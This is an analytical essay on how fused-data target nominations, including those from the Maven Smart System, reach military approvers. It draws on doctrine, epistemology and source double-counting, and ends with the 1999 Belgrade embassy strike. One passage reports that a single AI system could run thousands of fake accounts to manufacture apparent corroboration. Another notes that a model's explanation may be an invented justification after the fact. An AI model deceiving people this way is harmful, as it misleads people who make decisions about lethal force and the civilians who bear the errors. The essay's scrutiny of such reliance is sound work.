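# Target nominations built from fused data: what the approving human can and cannot check

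## How a fused target nomination reaches the person who approves it

A target nomination is a formal proposal for armed forces to attack a person, object or place, sent to someone with the authority to approve it. In the US military and some others, software now assembles much of the material behind these proposals. It combines satellite and drone imagery, intercepted signals, phone records and the outputs of machine-learning models into a single on-screen entry, a process usually called fusion. The approver, who is a commander or a commander's delegate, decides on the entry. Reviewers, such as intelligence analysts, targeting officers and legal advisers, may check it first.

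Suppose the nominated target is a two-storey building at the edge of a town. The approver sees its outline on a map, with three icons beside it for imagery, intercepted signals and phone records. There is also a confidence figure of 87 per cent and a two-line summary: "Probable command post of a local armed group; repeated visits by a known commander's phone." The approver probably also sees a proposed weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians, though nobody in the chain knows who sleeps on the ground floor. The approver does not see when the satellite took the picture, or whether the signals and phone records both come from the same handset, which would mean there are two sources rather than three. The 87 per cent could be the chance that the phone is the commander's, that the building is a command post, or only that the object in the picture is a building. The summary may have been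 written by an analyst or by a language model.

### From raw data to a target record

US joint doctrine, the common guidance for American forces operating together, describes publicly and in detail how such an entry comes about, mainly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

The process starts with collection, in which satellites, drones, listening posts and people gather data under a plan based on the commander's goals. In detection, an analyst or a computer-vision model then marks something in the data as worth attention, such as a vehicle, an antenna or a handset that appears repeatedly. Fusion combines detections and reports into one estimate. In the invented case, it linked a building, a man and a selector (an identifier, such as a phone number or SIM code, that analysts use to follow a device) to produce the single claim that a commander works there. Each link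 is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the photograph is sharp and the intercept genuine. To check these links, a reviewer needs provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and what people or software did to it.

Once staff have identified a potential target, they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages containing the intelligence, planning data and legal information. The folder is filed under an identification code from a national database. Strike lists draw on that authoritative database, so a mistake in it carries over into the lists. For years it has been the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Pentagon intends to replace with a system called MARS. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Target Development Standards* (2016), since replaced by later editions, allowed only accounts with the right producer code to create, update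 or delete records in the controlled part of MIDB. Other producers had to submit a new record or a change request for the responsible organisation to review. The rule protects the records from careless edits, but it also means that an officer who spots a mistake in the entry for the building may have no power to correct it.

Analysts add detail until the target counts as fully developed. Under the 2018 doctrine, this means there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for acting against it, though how much is enough is a matter of judgment.

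### Vetting, validation and approval

Two checks with easily confused names follow. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, above all whether the place or person serves the enemy in the way the folder claims. Validation checks whether the target is lawful and fits the commander's aims and rules. For the invented building, the vetting analysts would check whether it is a command post, while the validation board would consider whether the force may attack a command post in that spot and whether doing so would help.

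Under the 2018 doctrine, vetting is optional and the commander decides whether to start it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. They don't require it for every target because intelligence agencies would then have less attention left for the difficult cases. This is a reasonable way to limit analysts' workload, but somebody has to suspect a target before sending it for vetting, and a record can be wrong without giving anyone cause for suspicion. The agencies' answers also don't bind the commander, who learns more about the target's risk and uncertainty but keeps full authority to strike it.

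Validation, by contrast, is a step in both of the doctrine's main forms of targeting. A board or similar body normally validates planned targets by comparing each one with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine describes validation as a check on "vetted" targets, even though it makes vetting optional. A target can therefore be validated without any outside agency having reviewed the facts. It will still have passed the command's own quality control, and a careful board can ask about the facts, since legality depends on them. The Joint Staff reissued the publication in September 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists vetting and validation as separate items, within a one-hour lesson on managing target lists.

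A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law and the rules of engagement but does not approve the target. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said the joint process requires lawyers to participate routinely. It also cited newspaper reporting that US forces had routinely circumvented that process.

Target folders are long, and a commander who read every one would have time for little else, so staff condense each folder into a brief. They add calculations of which weapons would do the job, an estimate of collateral damage and the odds that the weapon gets through. Of these, only the brief deals with whether the target is what it appears to be. Planners then present the plan as a whole, and the commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list of targets ranked by priority. The formal decision can therefore apply to a list, while the evidence for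 any one target is two documents away, in its folder. A commander may delegate the approval, but targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The required steps are development to the common standard, validation (which includes checking compliance with the law and the rules of engagement) and approval by the commander or a delegate. Vetting is at the commander's discretion. Under the preface, commanders may depart from the doctrine, though obviously not from the law, when they judge that exceptional circumstances call for it.

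### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available for this process depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance and either schedule for attack or hold ready. Most are fixed, such as bridges, depots and headquarters. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a shed or a target already on the list that unexpectedly comes within reach.

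Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Detection happens in the "find" step. In the "fix" step, staff point more sensors at the object and fuse the data to establish what it is and where it is. The "target" step begins with validation, so targets are still validated when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the same general standards of diligence apply as in deliberate targeting, but that staff may know the target in less detail at the time of the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the approval process can be much shorter.

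Deliberate targeting leaves more time for review, but its folders can sit for years, and a file that somebody once checked thoroughly may describe a building that has since changed its use. A strike in February 2026 hit a school in Minab, Iran, whose building had belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base until some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security.

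### What the Maven Smart System takes in and puts out

The US military now does much of this work with one piece of software, the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a useful description of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

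The system takes in drone video, radar images, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system combines these into a shared map that users can act on. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put yellow boxes around them, and human analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels. A user can select a detection, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Language models also answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

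Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the other 97 per cent gathering data. If that is even roughly right, fusion software could free many hours for scrutiny, which is part of the case for using it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but its supporting figures measure speed and staffing and don't show how often the faster process is wrong.

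The US military says that Maven does not select targets, or remove them, by itself. Public demonstrations fit that statement, since in them a person picks the detection and a person orders the strike. Still, the yellow boxes steer where people look, and an object without a box may get no human attention at all. (Before Maven, to be fair, some drone footage got none either.)

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Its main example of a nominating system is Israel's Lavender. According to Israeli intelligence analysts interviewed by reporters, Lavender gives people a risk score based on data such as phone metadata and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. Wood and colleagues worry that nominating systems let people hand over the judgment of who might die, which software for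 processing intelligence need not do. They also concede that both kinds can make exactly the same mistakes. That concession matters more to an approver than the distinction does, because if the software has tied a phone to the wrong man, the error reaches the nomination whether a person or a program wrote the final entry. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that US officials confirmed AI had processed intelligence in the Iran campaign and had helped analysts identify potential targets, so in practice the two functions are closely linked.

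### Three gaps between the evidence and the approver

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This wording comes from Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

An approver who tries to do this for the invented building first encounters a disclosure gap, which is evidence that exists but does not appear on the screen. The date of the photograph is in the folder. Somebody left out an analyst's note of doubt when shortening the folder to a brief. The intercept is in a classified system that the approver is not allowed to access. In each case somebody has the missing item and could produce it if given permission and a reason.

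There is also a time gap when the approver can open evidence but cannot check it before the decision is due. The file might hold forty hours of video and a stack of intercepts in a language the approver does not read, or a model's score that a specialist would need a week to analyze. More reviewers, better tools or a later deadline would help.

The collection gap consists of facts that no sensor or record captured. Suppose a family moved into the ground floor last week, they keep their phones off, and cloud covered the town on the two days they were outdoors. A reviewer with every file, every clearance and unlimited time would close the disclosure gap and the time gap, but would still not find the family. The collection gap differs in kind from those two because closing it requires new collection, such as another flight or a question to someone who lives in the town. Until that happens, the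 approver is deciding without the missing information.

It is also the hardest gap to notice. If the system labels a civilian as a fighter, a false positive, the reviewer can see the label and question it. A false negative is harder to catch because the system has failed to flag someone who is there, and the reviewer cannot tell from the screen whether analysts searched for civilians and found none or never searched. The confidence score does not reveal the gap either if the software calculates it only from the data it has. In principle, a score could account for what sensors tend to miss if people had compared earlier scores with what the strikes actually hit. That comparison requires an independent check, one that does not rely on the same source, record or model as the claim. More drone video from the same height may show a collapsed roof but not the people under it, and the nomination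 would then be recorded as correct.

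## When an approver may rely on evidence that cannot be checked

An approver who acted only on verified evidence would approve almost no targets, with or without software. So before asking how to check a nomination, it helps to settle when an approver may reasonably proceed without checking. Philosophers have studied this question for decades, mostly in relation to doctors, scientists and courtroom witnesses, and much of what they found also applies to target approval.

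### Relying on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe something without having evidence for it. If an analyst has good reasons to believe that a building is a command post, and the approver has good reasons to believe that the analyst has them, then in Hardwig's view the approver's belief is rational too. This holds even if the approver has not done the analyst's work, could not do it and would not understand the result. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because one person cannot master all the evidence.

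This permission has limits. The approver's reasons are about the analyst rather than the building, and learning that the analyst has evidence does not strengthen the case that the building is a command post. A chain of people relying on one another must also end with somebody who has the evidence. If the commander trusts the brief, the brief's writer trusted the database, and nobody looked at the building, then no number of people in the chain can support the claim that it is a command post.

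Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something second-hand, or only the group as a whole knows it.

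A fused nomination can differ from Hardwig's scheme in who or what joins the findings. In Hardwig's scheme, somebody knows that if the first finding is true, the next one follows. In a fused nomination, software may have made that step when it linked the phone to the commander and the commander to the building. One specialist may understand the intercept and another the photograph, and both may be right, while nobody knows the reasons for the links. The approver is then relying on a program rather than a person who knows those reasons, and needs some other ground for trusting it.

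### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman thought laypeople could do better than the blind trust he found in Hardwig's account. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between two rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An approver is at a disadvantage because they usually have only one nomination and no rival to compare it with.

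Arguments help the approver least. Goldman doubts that a layperson can assess an expert's premises directly, but he sees an indirect sign of expertise when one side keeps answering objections and the other cannot. He adds that quickness and polish are poor guides. A two-line summary on a screen gives a conclusion, but no argument or objections. The approver can see how a nomination stands up to objections only if the command has someone argue against it and lets them hear the exchange. A language model's fluent explanation is not a substitute, because its fluency is a form of the polish that Goldman considers a poor guide.

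Agreement survives, on one condition. Let H be the claim that the building is a command post, and suppose that source X reports H and source Y agrees. X's report carries weight to the extent that X is likelier to make it when H is true than when H is false. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies that weight by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X reports H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X reports H and H is false)

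If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

Y does not need separate data, though. Goldman allows that someone who hears X's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees has added something. If a reviewer passes 90 per cent of the software's correct nominations and 30 per cent of its false ones, that reviewer's approval triples the odds that a nomination is correct. A reviewer who passes 98 per cent of both leaves the odds unchanged, and the signed form does not show which kind of reviewer approved the nomination.

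The closest thing software has to a professional credential is a certificate from whoever tested it. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, so the same condition applies. A certificate from evaluators who ran the vendor's own tests on the vendor's own data adds little to the vendor's claims. Independent testing is much stronger evidence, provided it covered the version in use and the kind of target being nominated.

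Evidence about interests is often the easiest to get, and it is almost as useful when the source is a program as when it is a person. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The people who built, sold and chose a targeting program have careers to protect, and a unit whose superiors count its targets has a reason to find more. Knowing this helps an approver decide whose assurances to discount, but it doesn't help much in deciding what a nominated building is.

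Goldman thinks that a track record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can judge one without becoming experts because many expert claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could confirm a prediction that an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Claims about a target often remain hard to check after a strike, because the building is rubble and the people who could say what it was may be dead. When an approver rejects a nomination, the force may never learn whether that was right. So a track record is available only where someone has investigated strikes afterwards to find out what was true, or run tests on cases with known answers.

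### Average accuracy and the single case

Suppose somebody has done that work and the record is good. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Goldman did much to develop, holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. The theory suits machines well, since people trust a thermometer without an explanation of its readings because thermometers of that make have read correctly before. On this view, the approver need not understand how the software linked a phone to a man. Some versions of the theory don't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but an approver who may have to defend a strike to an investigator needs some evidence that it is.

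The difficulty is deciding which past cases count. Suppose 1,000 of a system's nominations have been checked, and 900 were right. The system was right about 768 of the 800 vehicles and depots in open country (96 per cent), but only 132 of the 200 buildings in towns (66 per cent). It had nominated 20 of those buildings mainly on phone evidence, and was right about 11 of them (55 per cent). An approver considering another town building nominated mainly on phone evidence could truthfully give the system's accuracy as 90, 66 or 55 per cent.

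Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and no formula solves it. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and 20 examples are too few to tell a system that is right 55 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time. A sensible approach is to divide the record by whatever is known to cause errors, such as the type of target, the sensor and the age of the data, and to stop when the groups become too small to mean anything. That still leaves room for judgment. It does rule out the headline average, which in this example mostly describes trucks in open country. (How common real command posts are among the buildings searched matters as well.)

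### Trust by default and reasons to withdraw it

Even a well-chosen accuracy figure can stop applying when the approver learns of a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a reason for belief. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. Believing the speaker is reasonable until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the evidence without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. For the building, news that the commander sold his phone last month would undercut the nomination, while a reliable sighting of children arriving with schoolbags would partly rebut it.

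*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) bases its rule for using AI systems on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a system's output. It first considers a stricter position, preemption, under which people should replace their own reasoning with the output of any system that reliably outperforms them, on the grounds that mixing in a weaker judgment will, on average, only add errors. Lange thinks this is a mistake with AI because no system takes everything into account, and people impressed by a good record may assume that the system has already considered their doubts. AI output also lacks the hesitation that sometimes reveals when a question is beyond a human expert's competence.

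Lange proposes instead that users accept the output of a system with a proven advantage by default, but withhold or revisit that trust if they find any of four defeaters: the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated; the system shows evidence of bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or the user has independent information that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange describes the output as one reason among others, but when the user finds no defeater, the rule works much like preemption. How well the rule works therefore depends almost entirely on whether the user could find a defeater if there were one.

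An approver who sees only a summary usually cannot tell whether the evidence behind it has problems. Recognizing that a question falls outside the system's domain requires knowing where the system was tested and what kind of data the nomination is based on. Recurring errors show up across hundreds of cases, and one approver sees a fraction of them, often without learning how they turned out. The approver sees disagreement only if the person who wrote the summary included it. Independent information might reveal a problem, for instance if the approver has driven past the building or read a report from another unit, but having it is largely luck. A summary that shows no problems is therefore little evidence that the underlying file has none.

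Lange accepts that few current systems qualify for trust by default. A system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to detect defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a particular output. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors can second-guess odd results. A targeting system that shows approvers only a summary fails the last condition, however accurate it is. The approver could delegate the search for defeaters to someone who has the full folder and a duty to report them, but would then need to know that this person actually looked.

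### Whether a high probability is enough

Even if the 87 per cent on the screen is accurate, comes from the right class of cases and there is no known reason to set it aside, some philosophers and lawyers would still hesitate to rely on it. They usually explain why with the example of a bus accident. In one version, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts will readily rely on the witness but will typically refuse to rely on the market share, although the chance of error is the same.

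Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the difference between the witness's report and the company's market share to causes. If the bus was blue, that explains why the witness saw a blue bus. The market share has no such connection with this accident. Thomson argues that causally connected evidence provides something like a guarantee, so that a correct verdict is not just luck. She does not claim that it makes the conclusion more probable.

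*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) offered a different test, which is whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would have found differently. A court relying on the market share would still have blamed the same company, because the share would have stayed at 70 per cent.

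An approver can ask whether each item in a nomination would look any different if the building were an ordinary house. The claim that most buildings on the street belong to the armed group fails this test, because it would be just as true if this building were the one family home. A recent picture of military antennas on the roof does much better. Risk scores for people can mix both kinds of evidence. Frequent changes of handset may result from belonging to an armed group, which makes them connected evidence in Thomson's sense, though weak, because people change phones for many reasons. Living in a certain district is closer to market-share evidence. It does not matter whether a computer produced the figure, and Thomson notes that statistics can be individualised evidence when the alleged fact would help explain them.

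Signature strikes are a wartime version of the bus case. The attacker does not know who the people are, but their behaviour fits a pattern. A legal article quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) concludes that some of these strikes clearly comply with the rule that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, while others either break the rule or require evidence about the target that the United States is unlikely to have beforehand.

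There are good replies to all this. The witness's 70 per cent is also a statistic, since about 30 in every 100 buses she calls blue will belong to someone else. Both kinds of evidence also depend on the choice of comparison class, a problem that Enoch and colleagues acknowledge but set aside. The most damaging reply is their own concession that, if you were choosing a criminal justice system for your children, you should prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people over one whose verdicts better qualify as knowledge. Ronald Allen, a legal scholar, objects in *Critical Method for the Evaluation of Evidence* (2022) that this kind of philosophy treats legal systems as static and bound by rules, when they are complex and adaptive. Armed forces differ from courts in further ways, so an approver should not treat sensitivity as a legal test.

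Enoch and colleagues still think the law has a practical reason to care about it. If nearly everyone in a stadium has sneaked in without a ticket, and a court convicts on that proportion alone, a spectator has no legal reason to buy a ticket, because the court will convict him either way. Similarly, if living in a certain district were enough to put a man on a target list, staying out of the armed group would not protect him. Secrecy weakens the parallel, since he may not know the criteria, but people can learn about them from who gets killed.

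### What the stakes change

Thomson also argued that the burden of making sure grows with what others stand to lose. If you ask whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, I can say yes from memory, because a mistake would only mean a short walk for you. If a mistake would lead to something terrible for you, I ought to get up and look. She weighs the loss from acting on something false against the loss from failing to act on something true.

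Let p be the probability that the target is what the nomination claims, L the harm done by striking if it is not, and G the harm prevented by striking if it is. Striking has the better expected result only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed L ÷ (L + G). If L and G are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a mistaken strike would do nine times the harm that a correct one prevents, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the 87 per cent on the screen falls short. This is why one confidence threshold for all targets makes no sense. The calculation does not replace the law of war, under which a large expected gain does not entitle a commander to attack a civilian home.

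Waiting for better evidence may also kill people, for example if a launcher is about to fire on a town. That risk justifies quick approval only where delay would do harm, which it usually would not for a fixed building that has been in the database for years. The approver also has a heavier burden than the person in Thomson's icebox example, who bears the loss from relying on the answer and can decide how much risk to take. When an approver relies on a nomination, the family on the ground floor bears the loss.

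### The comparison with analysts

The best defence of relying on systems that nominate targets from fused data is that commanders have always depended on people whose work they could not check. Generals in earlier wars did not read the intercepts or measure the shadows in photographs themselves. They relied on analysts who were sometimes tired, frightened or keen to please. If tests show that a system makes fewer mistakes than those analysts did on the same kind of target, insisting on analysts means accepting more mistaken strikes for the comfort of a familiar method. People living near the target would presumably choose the more accurate process, whether analysts or a system ran it.

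Wood and colleagues cite a general defence of this kind, a 2024 paper in which Fritz argues that people should defer to decision-support systems under certain conditions. They also insist that criticisms of one military AI system may not apply to another. The same caution should apply to praise, so a good result in recognising tanks is no reason to trust a system's inferences about who commands whom.

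Critics answer that people can question an analyst. Hardwig points out that an expert under cross-examination may concede an outsider's point, even though only experts can judge how much it matters. Software can increasingly answer questions too, but its answers help the approver only if they describe what actually produced the nomination rather than a plausible justification made up afterwards. Analysts also rationalise, but they can go back to the picture, notice that the shadows are wrong for the stated date and withdraw the claim. An approver who reads only the brief and never speaks to the analyst loses that advantage, and is in much the same position as when relying on a program.

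The second difference is in how analysts and AI systems express doubt. Many systems attach a probability to their output, so Lange's complaint that AI shows no hesitation is too broad, and a well-tested probability is more useful than an analyst's worried tone. But that probability applies only to the question the system was built to answer. An analyst asked whether the phone is in the building can reply that this is the wrong question, because the commander's brother uses it now.

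Accountability is harder to weigh. A careless analyst can lose a clearance or a career, and fear of that encourages care but can also encourage silence. Hardwig's list of good reasons for refusing to defer to an expert includes refusing to admit mistakes, covering for colleagues and giving in to social pressure, which are failings of people with something to lose. A program faces no such penalties, so neither the deterrent nor those temptations apply to it. People can still hold its developers, its testers and the officer who put it into service accountable, as long as records show who did what.

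A fault in a shared model can affect every nomination of a certain type on the same day, in every headquarters that uses the model, whereas a careless analyst affects only the cases they handle. But the model's fault is easier to find by testing, because the model will often repeat it, and one correction can fix it everywhere. Relying on software can therefore be at least as reasonable as relying on analysts, but only if somebody is testing for such faults, and the long history of trusting analysts is no reason to skip those tests.

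### What responsible reliance requires

An approver who cannot personally check the evidence needs:

- a named person who has examined the underlying material, including the links that software made, and who can answer questions before the decision;
- an error rate for targets like this one, which people with no stake in the answer have compared with what proved to be true;
- a count of the sources that are really independent of one another;
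- a report from someone who searched for defeaters, with any dissent left in;
- at least one item of evidence that would probably have looked different if the target were civilian;
- the authority to refuse or wait, and a demand for evidence that rises with the harm a mistake would do.

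## Tracing a nomination back to its sources

To count the independent sources behind a nomination, a reviewer has to trace each claim back to the person or sensor that first recorded it. The three icons beside the invented building show that three kinds of data arrived, but they don't help much with tracing, because most of the information linking the data to their origins was dropped before the data reached the screen, usually for sensible reasons.

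### How attribution gets lost

Fusion engineers often describe that route with the JDL model, which the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research group, proposed in the 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls it the de facto standard. Level 0 cleans up raw signals, and level 1 works out what objects are present and where. Level 2 relates objects and events to one another, and level 3 estimates the threat they pose. Levels 4 and 5 manage the process itself, for example by adjusting the sensors and fitting the output to its users. For the invented building, "there is an antenna on the roof" is a level 1 claim, "the commander works here" is level 2, and "attacks are directed from here" is level 3. Each claim depends on the ones below it, so a mistake about the antenna can carry through to the claim about attacks.

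Suppose the earliest source for a nomination is one phone call, recorded by a listening post in March. In it, a man says the boss will be at the house by the mill. The linguist who translates the call notes that the line was poor and that "boss" might mean an employer.

An analyst or a program then turns the call into a detection, with a handset, a place, a time and the label "commander". Detections have to be short because people search thousands of them at once. They leave out the audio and often also the linguist's caveat and the details of the sensor, including how far off its location estimate could be. Wood and colleagues describe another Palantir platform, MetaConstellation, which the company says lets users set rules that trigger automatic alerts. An analyst who receives an alert learns that the data met the rule, but has to open the data to see how narrowly.

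The system next matches the detection to an entity, meaning a person, building or vehicle that already has a record. Suppose it gives the commander a score of 0.62 as the handset's likely user and his brother a score of 0.58. It attaches the call to the commander's record. If it stores only that match, nobody who opens the record later will know that the brother scored almost as high.

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Software typically compares the records field by field, gives more weight to rare agreements (a shared phone number counts for more than a shared surname), and merges the records if the total passes a threshold. A false merge combines two people's histories into one person's record. This can also happen in a chain, where record A resembles B and B resembles C, so the software merges all three although A and C have nothing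 in common. A missed match leaves one person with two records that appear to corroborate each other. Merged records also tend to lose their dates. The March call and a six-year-old property record may share one "last updated" field, and nobody can separate them again unless the software kept the originals.

Finally, a person or a language model writes the summary, which usually leaves out dissent. The phrase "repeated visits by a known commander's phone" omits the view of the analyst who thought the building was the mill's office. The word "known" also hides the matching step, in which the commander's match score was four hundredths higher than his brother's.

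This can happen even when everyone is careful. An approver could not work from raw audio, and software can automatically keep links back to the originals. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that AI still makes the problem worse by adding uncertainty about where data came from, especially when developers train one model on synthetic data generated by another. This is a fair concern about detection models, because a target folder is unlikely to describe their training data, but the article gives no figures for how often the problem has spoiled a nomination.

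### Counting one source three times

Once the links to the originals have gone, one source can easily pass for several. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings searched are really command posts, and that three reports point to this one. Each report is ten times likelier to appear if the building is a command post than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, 1 to 99, by the weight of each new piece of evidence:

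- If the three reports are independent, the odds are 1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000/99, a probability of about 91 per cent.
- If all three repeat one source, the odds are 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 buildings are command posts, and a source flags 80 per cent of the command posts and 8 per cent of the other buildings. One source alone will flag 80 command posts and 792 other buildings. Three independent sources with these rates will agree on about 51 command posts and only 5 other buildings, because they seldom make the same mistake about the same building. The approver's screen shows three icons whether the sources are independent or two of them copy the third, but if two are copies, all three will agree on the same 872 buildings, more than nine in ten of which are not command posts.

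Reports are independent if, once you know what the building really is, learning of one doesn't change how likely another is. Many real reports are neither fully independent nor simply copied. Goldman's ratio for agreement covers these cases. If each later report only doubles the odds, the final odds are 1/99 × 10 × 2 × 2, a probability of about 29 per cent.

Copying is the simplest cause of double counting. For example, a partner agency receives a summary of the March call, rewrites it and sends it back as its own report. Double counting is harder to spot when one report is the reason another sensor was tasked. Suppose the command sends a drone to the mill because of the call, and the image analyst reads the transcript before watching the video. The video is new evidence, but the label "command post" comes partly from the call. Two teams can also rely on the same source without exchanging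 reports, for example if both located the house on the same outdated map or used the same detection model.

Agreement between sources is easy to fake on social media. Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* that a single AI system can run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own character and posting history. A thousand posts about fighters at the mill might then have one author. Krohley wants armed forces to feed their software more first-hand observations from people on the ground. This would help here, but a soldier who only repeats a rumour from the market doesn't add a separate source.

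The error can also compound. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, points out that combining an estimate with itself, as if it were new, wrongly halves its variance, the usual measure of uncertainty. Systems that exchange estimates can make this mistake when one sends its estimate to another and later receives it back as apparent confirmation. After ten such halvings, the stated variance would be about a thousandth of its original value, even though no one had looked at the building again.

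### Conservative fusion and its price

Engineers who build robots and tracking systems have long faced this problem, and they have a standard defence for estimates such as positions. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case. Two independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, combine into one with a variance of 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, the combined variance should still be 1. When engineers know how much the errors overlap, they can calculate the correct variance, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Often they don't know, so they can use a rule called covariance intersection instead.

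A covariance matrix is a table that records how uncertain each part of an estimate is and how the errors move together. If the two estimates have matrices P₁ and P₂, the rule gives the combined matrix P as:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

The inverse of each matrix measures how much information the estimate contains. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two amounts. Covariance intersection instead takes their weighted average, so information that both estimates contain does not count twice. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is chosen to make the result as precise as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection where separate systems combine their tracks and where a system reuses an old map, since treating such estimates as independent produces overconfidence.

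Covariance intersection loses precision when the sensors' errors are in fact independent. Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle to within about 10 metres east to west but only 30 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. Fusing them as independent sources gives an error of about 9.5 metres each way, while covariance intersection gives about 13.4 metres, which is about 40 per cent wider. The wider estimate is still a better all-round fix than either sensor provides alone. When both estimates concern a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than keep the more precise one.

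The same idea applies to yes-or-no claims, where its drawback is starker. If the weights on the three reports about the building must add up to one, their combined effect is a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, and the resulting probability is 9 per cent even if the reports were independent. A command that always reasoned this way would rarely mistake repeated reports from one source for proof, but it would also reject some real command posts despite excellent evidence.

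So it helps to find out where reports came from. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the conservative bound as "overpessimistic but computable". *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) recovers some of the lost precision by using what is known about the errors that estimates share. Similarly, if a reviewer can show that the drone crew never saw the transcript, the imagery can count in full as evidence about the building.

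*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that covariance intersection avoids overconfidence only if none of the estimates it combines understates its own error. This matters for targeting because the rule cannot correct a location that somebody got wrong by 300 metres and recorded as exact.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

That happened in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 members of staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away. The CIA's director, George Tenet, testified at a congressional hearing that July, and The Independent reported from the hearing that the headquarters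 was the only target of the conflict that the CIA had nominated.

*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the official American account that Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, gave the Chinese government. The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. Officers consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which marked the building. An intelligence officer in Washington then took three landmarks with known addresses about a mile to the east (two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party), drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and carried the street numbers over. This works only if parallel streets have the same numbering, and these did not. The US military teaches the technique for finding rough positions in the field, but Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision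 targeting.

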